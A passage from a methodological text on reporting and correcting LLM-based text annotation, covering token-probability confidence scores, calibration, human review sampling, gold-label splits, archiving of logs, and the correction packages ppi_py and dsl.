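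| Availability of probabilities | Available for the 20 most probable tokens | Readers can see whether the scholar had to use a substitute |
| Source of the confidence score | Sum over spellings, then renormalised | Raw and renormalised scores can differ greatly |
| Calibration on the study's own material | ECE of 0.097 before correction, with accuracy for each score group | Results from other texts may not apply |
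| Review rule | All labels below the top group, and a random 5% of the rest | The weighted correction needs the chances of selection |
| Coverage | 50% accepted without review | Readers can see how much rests on labels nobody checked |
| Reviewer agreement | Two coders agreed on 440 of 500 texts before discussion | The gold labels are only as reliable as the coders |
| Errors among accepted cases | 15 in 250, of which 14 were false "Yes" labels | The direction of the errors determines the bias |
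| Stored outputs | Replies, labels and unrounded log probabilities | Others can repeat the analysis after the model's retirement |

If the service withholds probabilities, the fourth and fifth rows should list the substitute and either the number of runs or the exact request for stated confidence. The report should also give the estimate before and after correction, here 62% and 55.8%, so readers can see how much the hand-coded sample changed the result.

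Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, similarly advise researchers to record the prompt, model version, settings and time of each request, describe the data and log the outputs. They also recommend keeping earlier prompts, because a small revision can change the labels. Their sample log has columns for the model's score and written reasoning. A study that relies on confidence should add columns for the token probabilities, each item's chance of being selected for review and the reviewer's decision.

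The guide goes further than the checklist on archiving. It recommends keeping code, prompts and logs in a version-controlled repository and depositing a permanent copy. It also warns that logs can contain copyrighted or personal material. A scholar who can't publish the editorials could still release an identifier for each one with its labels and probabilities, which is enough to repeat the correction.

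Fang and colleagues also recommend dividing the gold labels into three parts: 10% to 20% for developing prompts, 40% to 60% for choosing among them and 20% to 30% for the final test. The prompt that scores best in a comparison usually does so partly by chance, so its final accuracy and calibration should both be measured on gold labels that were not used to develop or choose it.

They suggest a gold sample balanced across categories, which helps to test accuracy on rare labels. This needs care when the study estimates a share, because a sample with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" editorials does not represent a collection in which the model labels 62% "Yes". The scholar can still balance the sample by the model's labels if she records the chance of selection for each label and uses the weighted formula.

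Software is available for all of this. According to the guide, the Python package *ppi_py* corrects errors in the outcome of a regression, while the R package *dsl*, which implements the method of Egami and colleagues, also handles errors in an explanatory variable. A scholar could use either to study whether regional papers were more likely to support the bill. To study whether papers that supported the bill later lost readers, she would need *dsl* or a similar package, because the label would be the explanatory variable, as in Farahat's study of pay.
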